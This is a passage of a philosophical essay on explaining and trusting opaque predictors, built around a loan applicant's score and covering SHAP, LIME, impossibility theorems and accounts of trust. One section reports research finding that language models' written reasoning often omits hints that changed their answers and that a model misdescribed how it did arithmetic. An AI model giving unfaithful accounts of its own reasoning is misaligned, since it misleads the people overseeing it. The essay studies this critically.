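LIME's decline is expected given its fourth step, since a weighted sum cannot represent a product. Katakam chose the tasks and was proposing a rival method, which scored best on most of the measures. The answer key is also flawed, because it records which columns affected the outcome rather than which columns the trained network used. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random noise, so they may well have used some irrelevant columns. An explanation that gave weight to those columns would then describe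 the network accurately, even though the columns had no effect on the outcome.

### What attribution cannot tell the applicant

SHAP and LIME are attribution methods, which give each input a number for its share in the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that an important family of these methods, which includes SHAP, can fail at what people use them for. Two properties define the family. The contributions sum to the difference between the score and the average score, as −0.075 and −0.055 do. And if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's contribution is the same as it would be if that input were considered alone.

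Suppose our applicant sees that her debts contributed −0.055 and wants to know whether paying some of them off would raise her score. The theorem shows that, for predictors as flexible as ordinary neural networks, she cannot tell from this number. SHAP compares her with other applicants, many of whose debts are nothing like hers. Someone could change her −0.055 to almost any other number by altering how the predictor treats people with debts of 50,000 euros, without affecting the score of anyone with debts near 12,000. In the same way, one could build two predictors that both give her debts −0.055, even though one raises her score when she repays and the other lowers it. Someone who knows only the contributions can do no better than guess which predictor she faces.

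The theorem concerns the worst case, and it does not apply to simple weighted sums, for which most attribution methods work well. A network used in practice, such as a lender's, might not be a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including tables and images. They trained ten networks on each and checked whether one could tell from the attributions if raising an input would raise or lower the output. SHAP did little better than guessing. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but on images they were also close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the predictor repeatedly on altered inputs, which is also how the lender would check a counterfactual.

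### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Even a faithful explanation may depend on which of several good models the lender happened to choose. This was the main subject of Thackshanaramana's study, cited above for its accuracy figures. Thackshanaramana took the roughly two thirds of test cases on which all five models gave the same yes or no, and compared the SHAP rankings of the inputs for every pair of models. The five were logistic regression and the four more complex kinds of model, all built from decision trees. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons the rankings disagreed substantially, which the study defined as a rank correlation below 0.5. In 76.8% the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs.

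Disagreement was greater between model families than within them. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Among defendants in the COMPAS data whom a tree-based model and logistic regression both classed as high risk, the tree-based model gave the most weight to previous convictions and logistic regression gave the most to age.

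Some of the gap between families may come from how it was measured. Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values by one procedure for the tree-based models and by another for logistic regression, and the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 in a smaller comparison that used LIME. The study's most striking result came from a controlled experiment, in which models of the same kind with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while models of different kinds disagreed substantially in 61.9% of comparisons. The perfect agreement is probably an artefact, because the tree-based program used produces the same model from every seed unless the user tells it to sample the data.

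Schuster and Boge suggest judging two models' similarity by their outputs, and by that standard these results might count against SHAP. But two models can both output a rejection for the same loan applicant and still respond differently to a change in her file, just as two loan officers can refuse her for different reasons. A faithful method ought to report different explanations for such models.

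*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states this conflict as a theorem, with a computer-checked proof. It considers three properties one might want in a ranking of inputs by importance. A faithful ranking matches what the model being explained uses. A stable ranking stays the same if the lender retrains the model. A decisive ranking places one of every two inputs above the other.

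The proof is short. Suppose two inputs are closely related, such as salary and bonus, and one training run produces a model that relies more on salary while another produces a model that relies more on bonus. A decisive ranking must rank one input above the other, say salary above bonus. A ranking that is also stable must then rank salary higher for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

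To see how often this might affect applicants, Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 10,000 applications, five related kinds of income and three unrelated facts. They trained 25 models that differed only in their random seeds. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the lender used. The problem arises only when inputs are both closely related and about equally important. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, no pair of related inputs changed places, because one input in each pair was clearly more important than the other. Caraker and colleagues found at least one unstable pair in 52 of 77 public datasets.

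The theorem allows a faithful explanation of the one predictor that a lender uses, but that explanation may reflect an accident of training. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their attributions, which makes the ranking stable and puts salary and bonus in a tie. But the average describes a collection of models, and the lender used one of them to refuse the applicant. If that model relied on her bonus, the tie describes her score less faithfully, although it is a better guide to what lenders can learn from data like hers.

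### When language models explain themselves

A language model can write an explanation of its output in ordinary words. A lender might ask one to assess our applicant's file and write out its reasoning before giving a score. The result would resemble the readable chain of steps that early rule-based programs provided. But the written reasoning is also an output of the network, and it may not describe the computation that produced the score.

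Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

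Those models could use the hint without working anything out in writing. Later in 2025 the evaluation organisation METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them step by step, and found that the written reasoning then nearly always showed that the models had used the hints. Written reasoning therefore seems to be a better guide when a model cannot reach its answer without it. Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the percentages may be out of date. A model can probably score a short loan file without much written work, which makes its account of the score less dependable.

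Researchers can compare such accounts with the network's computation through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the size of the sum, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the way the model had done it.

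The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the network's computation. It also works on a simplified copy of the network, which raises Durán and Jongsma's question of why anyone should trust the copy. Lindsey and colleagues answered it with interventions of the kind Woodward describes. They changed components in the original network and checked whether the output changed as they expected from studying the copy. If researchers could do this for the lender's predictor, they would get a map of its internal components. That might help a developer find a fault, but someone would have to translate it into facts about income and debts before our applicant could use it.

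## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose the loan officer has followed the predictor's scores for two years without trouble. He would probably say that he trusts the predictor, and he might say the same of his doctor and his bus timetable. Philosophers have argued for forty years about whether "trust" means the same thing in all three cases.

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform as it should. The loan officer relies on the timetable when he leaves home at ten past eight to catch the quarter-past bus. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus a further element, but disagree about what it is. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a person or thing deserve trust. People can therefore trust someone who does not deserve it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as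 a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and whose patients very likely trusted her. Prejudice leads to the opposite mistake, when people refuse to trust someone who does deserve it.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), separated trust from mere reliance with a test that most philosophers have since adopted. A relationship is one of trust if it would make sense to feel betrayed, not just disappointed, when the other party fails. Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, so they were only relying on him.

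Baier distinguished trust from reliance by goodwill. A shopper may rely on a shopkeeper not to sell poisoned food because he cares about his profits, but she trusts him only if she also counts on him to want his customers unharmed. In Karen Jones's version, when we trust someone, we expect her to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". On either version, the loan officer can trust his doctor but not a printed timetable or the predictor, which have no goodwill toward anyone.

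The goodwill account of trust is hard to apply even to the doctor. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* reports a counterexample by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism and expect no goodwill. A patient whose surgeon dislikes him can reasonably feel betrayed if she operates carelessly, even though he never expected her goodwill.

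Russell Hardin's account allows a wider range of motives. On his view, to trust someone is to expect certain behaviour because of what one believes about their motives, which may include self-interest. The doctor, for example, wants to keep her patients and her reputation. The timetable and the predictor have no motives, but the bus company and the lender behind them do. The lender loses money on every default, so it has good reason to correct a predictor that approves the wrong people. It has less reason to correct one that refuses the wrong people, because it rarely finds out about them. On Hardin's account, the applicant therefore has weaker grounds for trusting the lender than the lender's shareholders do. Baier would probably object that counting on someone's self-interest is only reliance.

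Katherine Hawley's account of trust is based on commitments rather than motives. For Hawley, to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) repeats her example of John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may come to rely on the sandwiches, but they have no right to feel betrayed if he stops, because he never committed to bringing any. A doctor, by contrast, makes a commitment to her patients by taking on the role. A company that publishes a timetable arguably makes a commitment too, though the timetable itself cannot, so a passenger left at the stop has a complaint that Kant's neighbours lacked. Similarly, the lender may have made several commitments, such as judging each application on an accurate file, even though the predictor makes none.

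This seems to explain betrayal better than goodwill or motives do, because it identifies what the other party did wrong. It also makes the lender, rather than its software, the object of our applicant's trust.

Nguyen thinks all these accounts miss a kind of trust we have in objects. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold, and can give her whole attention to the climb. This trust is an unquestioning attitude, a settled disposition to rely on something without checking it. The loan officer can trust all three of our examples this way. He takes the pills his doctor prescribes without looking them up, walks to the stop without checking the timetable again, and copies 0.62 into the file without questioning it.

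Nguyen also argues that objects can, in a sense, betray us. People are only annoyed when a bookshelf collapses, but they react much more sharply when their car's steering fails, because they had made the car part of their own activity. The feeling is a kind of alienation, close to what people feel when their memory starts to fail. Nguyen does not attribute any moral failing to the objects, and he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind we have in people.

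The account fits the loan officer better than the applicant. He uses the predictor, but the lender uses it on her, so she has never made it part of anything she does. Nguyen finds it unnatural to say that a distant official who holds up someone's visa has betrayed them, and the loan applicant is in much the same position as the person waiting for the visa. An unquestioning attitude may also be a mistake, since people can stop checking things they ought to check.

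### Trusting a predictor or only relying on it

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that we can rely on AI but not trust it. In Ryan's analysis, someone who trusts another person to do something has confidence in them, believes them competent, is vulnerable to what they do, may feel betrayed if they fail, and thinks that they act from goodwill or a normative commitment. AI can meet the first three conditions, but it has no motives and cannot betray anyone. Some theorists treat trust as a calculation that the other party will perform, and AI could be trusted in that sense, but Ryan thinks they are describing reliance. Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. A loan officer who tells our applicant that "the system" refused her diverts responsibility in this way.

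Kelp and Simion reply that people constantly say they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's battered one, and that if Ryan is right, they are all mistaken. This objection is not very strong, because "trust" may have a looser sense when applied to objects. They also argue that people may refuse to rely on AI they do not trust, even where it diagnoses some cancers better than doctors. Some may, but the global survey by Gillespie and colleagues showed that people often rely on AI without trusting it.

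Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, go further than Ryan. They think developing "morally trustworthy" AI is unethical, because it encourages people to trust something that cannot be trustworthy, and unnecessary, because users only need to know how reliable a system is. They suggest giving users a reliability score such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of real positives that it finds. But such a score is an average over many cases, so the loan officer could know it exactly and still not know whether applicants like ours are among those the predictor gets wrong.

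Other philosophers extend trust to AI by requiring less of the trusted party. Durán and Pozzi describe several such attempts, including Philip Nickel's, which builds on the idea of discretion. Baier had already noticed that people we trust usually have some discretion in looking after what we entrust to them, and that they can abuse it by doing too much, like a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. In Nickel's example, a physician lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She hands over some of her own authority, and expects both that the system will work and that it ought to. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, the report of an international expert panel, similarly defines trust as giving a system discretionary power over a particular task. In this sense, a lender that lets its predictor automatically refuse applicants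 trusts it more than one that treats the score as advice to the loan officer.

Nickel avoids treating the system as a moral agent by placing the obligation on its designers and developers. Durán and Pozzi object that if these people are the ones who must answer for a failure, it is unclear whether the physician trusts the system at all or only trusts its designers and developers.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues drop the moral expectation. A physician begins by checking an AI system's recommendations against other evidence, and stops once she has seen enough good results. Ferrario and colleagues call her reliance without monitoring "simple trust". If she also believes that the system is trustworthy, she has a fuller kind of trust, which they call "paradigmatic trust". Durán and Pozzi ask why mere reliance should involve monitoring. The loan officer does not monitor his bookshelf, but it would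 be odd to conclude that he does more than rely on it. Nguyen can answer that a bookshelf is not part of its owner's activity in the way that a car is, but Ferrario and colleagues do not seem to have an answer.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, start from trustworthiness instead. They define it as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that things with functions have obligations of a kind. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so it ought to beat in a certain way. An artefact can get its function from its designer's intentions or from its history. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because people keep making them on account of how well earlier knives cut. Where the two sources conflict, history takes priority. A cancer detector designed to ignore the simplest tumours is therefore untrustworthy even if it does what its developer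 intended, since cancer detectors continue to exist only because they find tumours. Hawley's account has difficulty with this case if the only commitments a machine can have are those in its design.

J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup both object that Kelp and Simion's account is too permissive. YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. If it did so perfectly, it would count as maximally trustworthy, even if it did so by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. That seems right, but then calling a predictor trustworthy tells us little unless we specify what it is trustworthy at doing. If lenders adopted credit scoring because it raised profits, a predictor could be very trustworthy at raising profits and still give low scores to many rejected applicants who would have repaid.

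### Well-placed trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, build this specification into their definitions. They use the word "contract" for whatever a person expects of a model, such as that its answers are correct or that it does not discriminate by race. The contract may be implicit in ordinary use, but they think anyone discussing trust should state it. Their definitions are roughly these:

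- A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the model with respect to that contract if she believes it is capable of keeping it and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the model can do could change how far she trusts it.

The last definition rules out trust that is correct only by luck. Suppose the loan officer trusts a good predictor because its screens look professional. His trust is unwarranted, even though the predictor is good, because he would trust a bad predictor with the same screens just as much.

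Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, arranges the possibilities in a two-by-two table. A version of it, with the likely consequences added, looks like this:

| | The predictor is trustworthy | The predictor is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The user trusts it** | Well-placed trust | Misplaced trust, which leads to over-reliance |
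| **The user does not trust it** | Misplaced distrust, which leads to under-reliance | Trust rightly withheld |

Over-reliance is following a predictor when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. Trust is well placed when it matches the predictor's actual trustworthiness, which means withholding trust from bad predictors as well as trusting good ones. A campaign to raise trust in AI generally would increase trust in both kinds, which helps when the predictor is good and does harm when it is bad.

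An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a hospital's predictor sorts 100 scans by whether they show a tumour, and later tests reveal that it classified 80 correctly. A doctor working alone would have classified 70 correctly. The predictor was correct on 65 of the 70 scans from a new scanner but only 15 of the 30 from an old one, which is no better than chance. The doctor's accuracy is 70% on scans from either machine.

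| What the doctor does | Right decisions | Wrong answers followed | Right answers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the predictor | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Never follows it and decides alone | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it for the new scanner only | 86 | 5 | 15 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is an unreachable ideal. Because there are only two possible answers, a doctor who always knew when the predictor was wrong would know the right answer herself and would not need the predictor. The third row is achievable because she can see which scanner produced each image. She makes six more correct decisions than if she always followed the predictor, although neither she nor the predictor has become more accurate.

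Jacovi and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme case. A model that is right only half the time overall may still deserve some trust if an explanation shows which cases it gets right. For example, a credit-scoring model may do better for some groups of applicants than for others. They conclude that users need access to the patterns that distinguish the model's correct answers from its mistakes. In the hospital example, a breakdown of the test results by scanner would show these patterns without explaining how the predictor works.

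Even the doctor who follows the predictor only for the new scanner will follow five wrong answers. She over-relies on the predictor in those cases, but her trust is not misplaced, because she could not have told them from the other 65. Trust is a policy towards a kind of case, so a single error is weak evidence against it, while a run of errors is stronger evidence. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, treats trustworthiness as something a system has at a particular time and can lose. If the hospital buys a third scanner, the doctor should start checking the predictor's answers again.

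### The system or the people behind it

Our applicant cannot carry out this kind of test. She sees one score, and she may never learn whether she would have repaid. She deals with the lender, which chose the predictor and the threshold, and several writers think trust belongs with parties like the lender. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* reports the view of Savulescu and colleagues that trusting AI is a metaphor for trusting those who design and use it. Margit Sutrop holds a similar view. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, concludes that we should focus on making the social and technical setting around an AI system trustworthy, and not just the system itself. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, likewise treat trustworthiness as a property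 of a network in which people still play a fundamental role.

Trust in the people behind a system cannot wholly replace a judgement about the system itself. In Nguyen's example, a climber deciding whether to use an old rope gains little from knowing that the manufacturer meant well, because the decision depends on what has happened to the rope since it was made. Durán and Pozzi add that developers cannot always foresee how a system that learns will behave. Even an honest and careful developer can therefore produce a predictor that fails.

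The philosopher Fei Song proposes that we should trust a network if its people are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can still treat some groups unjustly. The lender might employ honest staff and use a predictor that is as accurate as its data allow, yet keep refusing people from one district because it has never lent there and so has no record of anyone repaying. The applicants would have good reason not to trust the result, even though everyone was doing their job. To be trustworthy for the applicants' purposes, then, the lender has to look for faults of this kind, which can arise without anyone doing wrong.

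She also needs a way to tell such a lender from one that only appears trustworthy. Ryan quotes O'Neill's observation that being trustworthy helps people to gain trust but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since deceivers attract trust and honest people often fail to. O'Neill has long argued that general levels of trust, which polls measure, are little use to anyone deciding whom to trust. A person needs evidence that this particular party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. For a lender, that might include published error rates, even unfavourable ones, tests by someone it does not pay, and a record of correcting its mistakes.

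Inkeri Koskinen doubts that people can vouch for an opaque system in this way, at least in science. Koskinen's argument, as Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, presents it, runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Science depends on well-grounded trust between the people and other agents who take part in it.

Premise 2: An AI application is not a suitable object of such trust, so a person must take responsibility for what it does.

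Premise 3: Nobody can take informed responsibility for the workings of an opaque application.

Conclusion: Where science uses opaque AI, the trust it depends on is missing.

Peters accepts the first premise and attacks the third with a version of the double-standard argument. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan cannot rule out that something irrelevant influenced her. We still accept her diagnosis because she can point to the plaques on the scan, describe her training and show that she has been right before. Peters argues that if opacity made informed responsibility impossible, we could not trust any scientist, which is absurd.

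This reply works only if Koskinen wants a complete account of what happened in the scientist's head. Peters quotes a narrower demand, that someone should be able to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. Two astronomers sorting galaxies can do this by writing a definition of a spiral galaxy. A third can then apply the definition to the same pictures and see whether she agrees, even if all three of their brains are opaque. The developers of a neural network usually have no such definition to offer.

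Peters has a stronger case about developers. They choose the training data, run the tests and can change the model when it makes errors, and Peters fears that Koskinen's view would let them disown the results. Koskinen replies that they remain morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools whose workings they cannot answer for. Peters is not satisfied, because developers control accuracy and testing, which are matters of knowledge as well as morals.

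Peters proposes that scientists can trust developers if their models are accurate, validated by experts, designed with scientists in the field and monitored in use, and if the models' explanations are understandable and sufficiently faithful. Faithfulness is the hardest requirement to meet, and Peters concedes that current methods may still be far from meeting it. Peters recommends checking whether LIME, SHAP and similar tools agree, but they have often disagreed. A better check is to mask the features an explanation highlights and see whether the model's performance drops, since this tests the model directly.

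Peters also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, which seems a sensible way to treat the lender. The developer of its predictor may be unable to say why our applicant's score was 0.62, but can tell her which past borrowers the predictor learned from, how often it is wrong about people with incomes near 30,000 euros, and who tested it. If she can have someone outside the lender check those answers, she has some reason to trust the lender with her application, and more reason than a fluent but untested explanation would give her.

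## Whether trust requires explanation

Many people would say that this lets the lender off too lightly. If nobody can explain why our applicant scored 0.62, they would argue, then published error rates and outside tests do not entitle the lender to use the predictor on her. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* gives the reasoning in brief: it is wrong to use a system that nobody can trust, and nobody can trust a system without understanding it. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

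Premise 1: People should use a predictor for high-stakes decisions only if it is appropriate to trust it.

Premise 2: It is appropriate to trust a predictor only if one can tell that it deserves trust.

Premise 3: One can tell that a predictor deserves trust only if one can explain its outputs.

Conclusion: People should use a predictor for high-stakes decisions only if they can explain its outputs.

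The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise has some exceptions. A doctor who confirms every answer with a biopsy can use a predictor without trusting it, but a lender cannot check whether an applicant will repay before lending to her. Someone who agrees with Ryan that we can rely on AI but not trust it can replace "trust" with "rely on" throughout without weakening the argument much. The second premise excludes trust that is right only by luck. It is plausible as long as someone else may do the checking, as when airline passengers leave inspecting the aircraft to engineers.

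Premise 3 is the controversial one. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collects statements of it, including one from NIST, the US standards agency, that explainability is necessary to determine that an AI system is trustworthy. Von Eschenbach also considers transparency necessary for trust. *Justifiability and AI* gives paracetamol as a counterexample, since people have trusted it for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. This shows that trust does not always require understanding, but it is less clear that the example carries over to predictors. Paracetamol is the same compound every year and human bodies hardly change, whereas a rise in unemployment can, within months, change who repays their loans.

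### Baron's argument and the replies

The journal *Philosophy and Technology* published an exchange on the subject in 2025. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the kinds of trust that need explanation do not suit AI, and that the kinds that suit AI do not need explanation. He set out his reasoning at more length in an Australian radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). It comes to this:

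The first premise is that strong trust involves expecting goodwill or moral commitment, and that it is appropriate only if one understands why the trusted party acts as it does.

Premise 2: Present AI systems have no minds capable of goodwill or moral commitment, so strong trust in them is a mistake.

Moderate trust involves relying on something without constantly questioning it, or giving it discretion over a task. Good evidence that the thing works is enough to justify this trust.

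Conclusion: No kind of trust that is appropriate for AI requires explanation.

Baron's example of strong trust is asking someone to look after a cat. If trusting her means expecting her to act from goodwill, it is reasonable only for someone who has some idea of her motives, though they don't need an account of her neurons. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that people trust one another in every sense of the word, and concludes that trust has arguably never demanded transparency. The two positions are compatible, since we can know a friend's motives without knowing how her brain works. It also follows that Shapley values for income and debts are the wrong kind of explanation for strong trust, because our applicant could learn nothing from them about the predictor's goodwill, even if it had any.

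Baron's third premise conflicts with the common argument. To defend it, he imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and discovers that it is very good at recommending recipes she likes. After enough good dinners, she can reasonably rely on it, even if explaining it is impossible in principle. Baron grants that an explanation would make relying on it easier. Someone who has counted a device's successes and failures has some evidence of how reliable it is, although Koskinen calls scientists' reliance on opaque AI blind. Baron's position is close to computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief in an algorithm's output even if the process is opaque.

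The alien device is an easy case, though, because its owner finds out the same evening whether a recipe was good, and a bad one spoils only a meal. The lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Baron also says that people partly decide whether to stop questioning a system, and that they sometimes stop because constant doubt would get in the way of using it. That is true, but people can decide to stop questioning a bad predictor just as easily. The decision is reasonable only if there is good evidence that the system performs well.

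Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that unexplainable systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron, arguing that the case for trusting such systems on a sound inductive basis is stronger than Fan thinks. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues separately in the same journal that opacity should not entirely prevent us from trusting AI. He keeps this conclusion modest and does not rule out other reasons for distrust. Baron and Robertson therefore reject premise 3 of the common argument. Mitchell rejects the step from opacity to distrust that the premise supports, while Fan accepts that step.

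Mitchell describes modern AI systems as so complex that nobody can reliably predict their behavior. Yet the lender may be unable to predict an applicant's score and still know how often such scores are misleading, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down without knowing which ones. If the systems were unpredictable in every respect, including how often they err, a good record would be no guide to the next case.

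A defender of Fan's conclusion could also argue that a record shows only that a predictor has worked. To infer that it will keep working, we need some reason to think that whatever made it work is still in place, and it seems hard to have such a reason without knowing what that was. This is a serious objection to relying on a bare count of successes. It is less serious when the record covers varied conditions, because a predictor that has done well through a recession and a boom probably does not depend on either. Explanations also ultimately rest on past experience, since even an engineer who understands exactly why a bridge stands has to assume that steel will behave as it has before.

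### Being trustworthy and being known to be trustworthy

Fan's title makes explanation necessary for a predictor to be trustworthy, while premise 3 makes it necessary for telling whether a predictor is trustworthy. These claims are easy to confuse. If explanation is a condition of trustworthiness, a predictor that nobody can explain does not deserve trust, whatever else we learn about it. If explanation is evidence of trustworthiness, such a predictor may still deserve trust, and we may be able to find that out another way.

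Suppose researchers publish a short formula tomorrow that reproduces every score the lender's network could give. The network will be the same and will refuse the same people. If we want only accurate scores from it, and it deserves our trust tomorrow, then it deserves our trust today. The formula would only give the lender better evidence that it does.

Whether trustworthiness requires explanation depends on what the trust is for. If a loan applicant trusts the lender to tell her what to change before she applies again, a lender whose predictor makes this impossible will fail her, however accurate its scores are. Jacovi and colleagues describe the risk to applicants as being refused a loan they deserve, or being charged a higher rate for it. On their account, applicants who have a choice show trust by believing that the model will work in their interest, which an opaque model could conceivably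 do.

The European Commission's expert group made explanation a condition of trust by definition, but a definition doesn't give anyone a reason to want explanations. One reason to want them is that they can help make a system trustworthy, because a developer who sees what the predictor relies on can repair its faults, though testing may reveal the same faults. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a similar view from the medical debate, that explainability is a means of establishing and maintaining trust and control, not an end in itself.

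Explanations seem to be better evidence that a predictor is bad than that it is good. Schuster and Boge note that existing studies show only that inconsistent explanations impair trustworthiness. Researchers still have to measure how strongly consistent explanations correlate with credible results. If an explanation shows that a lender's predictor relies on the hour at which people apply, the lender has a reason to worry. Learning that it relies on income and debts is mildly reassuring, since a bad predictor could weigh those same facts wrongly.

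### Running the predictor without opening it

Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, goes further than Baron by saying what should replace explanation. Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that being able to interpret it is neither. Patients who receive a pacemaker, for example, check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop, without learning anything about electronics.

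Shen borrows the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and makes it more precise. A contract specifies the cases a person cares about, the properties of the model's behaviour that matter to her, and a rule for what counts as success. The evidence consists of what Shen calls behaviour certificates, which can be test results or mathematical proofs about how a model of that kind must behave. How far a model *f* deserves trust under the contract is then a probability:

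P(*S*(*f*) = 1 | *B*)

Here *S*(*f*) equals 1 if the model succeeds by the contract's rule, and *B* is all the evidence about its behaviour. For our lender, the cases might be next year's applicants, the property might be how closely scores match repayment, and success might mean a difference of less than three percentage points. The formula does not require *B* to include an explanation. Shen treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test than a loan officer, whose answers may change because he is tired or remembers his last one.

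The claim of sufficiency is too strong. The lender could run its predictor on a million invented files without learning whether anyone repays. To test accuracy, it also needs to know what happened to real borrowers. Examining the inside of the network would not provide that information either, so this objection does little to weaken Shen's comparison with interpretability. The claim of necessity needs a qualification, because the applicant cannot run the predictor herself but might reasonably depend on an independent tester who can.

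Shen acknowledges that interpretability can reduce the amount of data a tester needs, and that it helps when people cannot say exactly what they want from a model. But people then have to decide whether to trust the explanations, and a transparent model that performs poorly can deserve less trust than an opaque one that performs well.

The disagreement between Shen and those who want explanations may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a tester changes the debts in thousands of files, records the scores and finds that, at incomes near 30,000 euros, each extra 1,000 euros of debt lowers the score by about 0.02. Shen would call this a finding about behaviour. On Woodward's account, it helps to explain the scores because it is a generalisation that can be used to answer what-if questions correctly. If premise 3 requires only explanations like this one, it is much easier to accept, and a lender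 can satisfy it without anyone understanding how the network works internally.

### When an explanation cannot be found

People may also be unable to meet the requirement in premise 3, even with a willing explainer. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. In one example, an expert has to explain why a model denied a loan and talks about feature-importance scores, when a comparison with familiar credit factors might have worked. The two people have enough knowledge in common, but the expert does not find it in time.

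In the model, an explainer knows *N* concepts and shares *k* of them with the listener. To explain a concept the listener lacks, she must connect it to a shared one. She does not know which concepts are shared, so she tries them one at a time. In the best case, where every concept connects directly to every other, she needs *N* / (*k* + 1) attempts on average. Greater expertise therefore makes explaining harder if the number of shared concepts stays the same. An expert with 300 concepts who shares ten with the listener needs about 27 attempts, and one with 3,000 who shares the same ten needs about 273.

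Each failed attempt also gives both parties a reason to think they have less in common than they hoped. Suppose they initially consider every amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt then has a one-in-two chance of success, the second about one in three, the third about one in four, and so on. If the effort of each attempt equals a fifth of the value of a successful explanation, they should give up after four failures, because the next attempt has only about a one-in-six chance. They may stop before discovering several concepts they share. People who start out confident that they have a certain amount in common will rationally persist for longer.

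Real explanations probably fail more often than the model implies, because it assumes that the explainer already has the explanation and that the listener will accept a chain of reasoning of any length. The developers of a neural network often have no explanation to give, and few applicants would sit through a long one.

But trust does not become appropriate just because an explanation fails. The listener can still refuse to use the output, as the common argument would require in a high-stakes case. Showing that she may accept it requires other evidence that the system is good. For this, Truong and colleagues recommend records that others can verify, built up separately for each field of use. People trust calculators for this kind of reason. Truong and colleagues thus give much the same answer to the central question as Baron does.

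Truong and colleagues are less content with trust than Baron is. They consider it an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust cannot adapt it, apply it independently or pass it on properly. A loan officer who merely trusts a model's output of 0.62 cannot work out on his own how it should change if the applicant proves that she has paid off a debt. They also worry that people will come to trust language models because of plausible but spurious explanations, and then ask for fewer genuine ones.

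### A long record and a short one

Suppose a lender has used the same opaque predictor for ten years, for the same kind of loan, in a region where jobs and interest rates have been steady. It has lent to 2,000 people with scores between 0.70 and 0.74, averaging 0.72. If the scores were accurate, about 1,440 of them should have repaid, and 1,450 did. Allowing for chance, the true repayment rate in this group is probably between 70.5% and 74.5%, above the lender's break-even rate of 70%.

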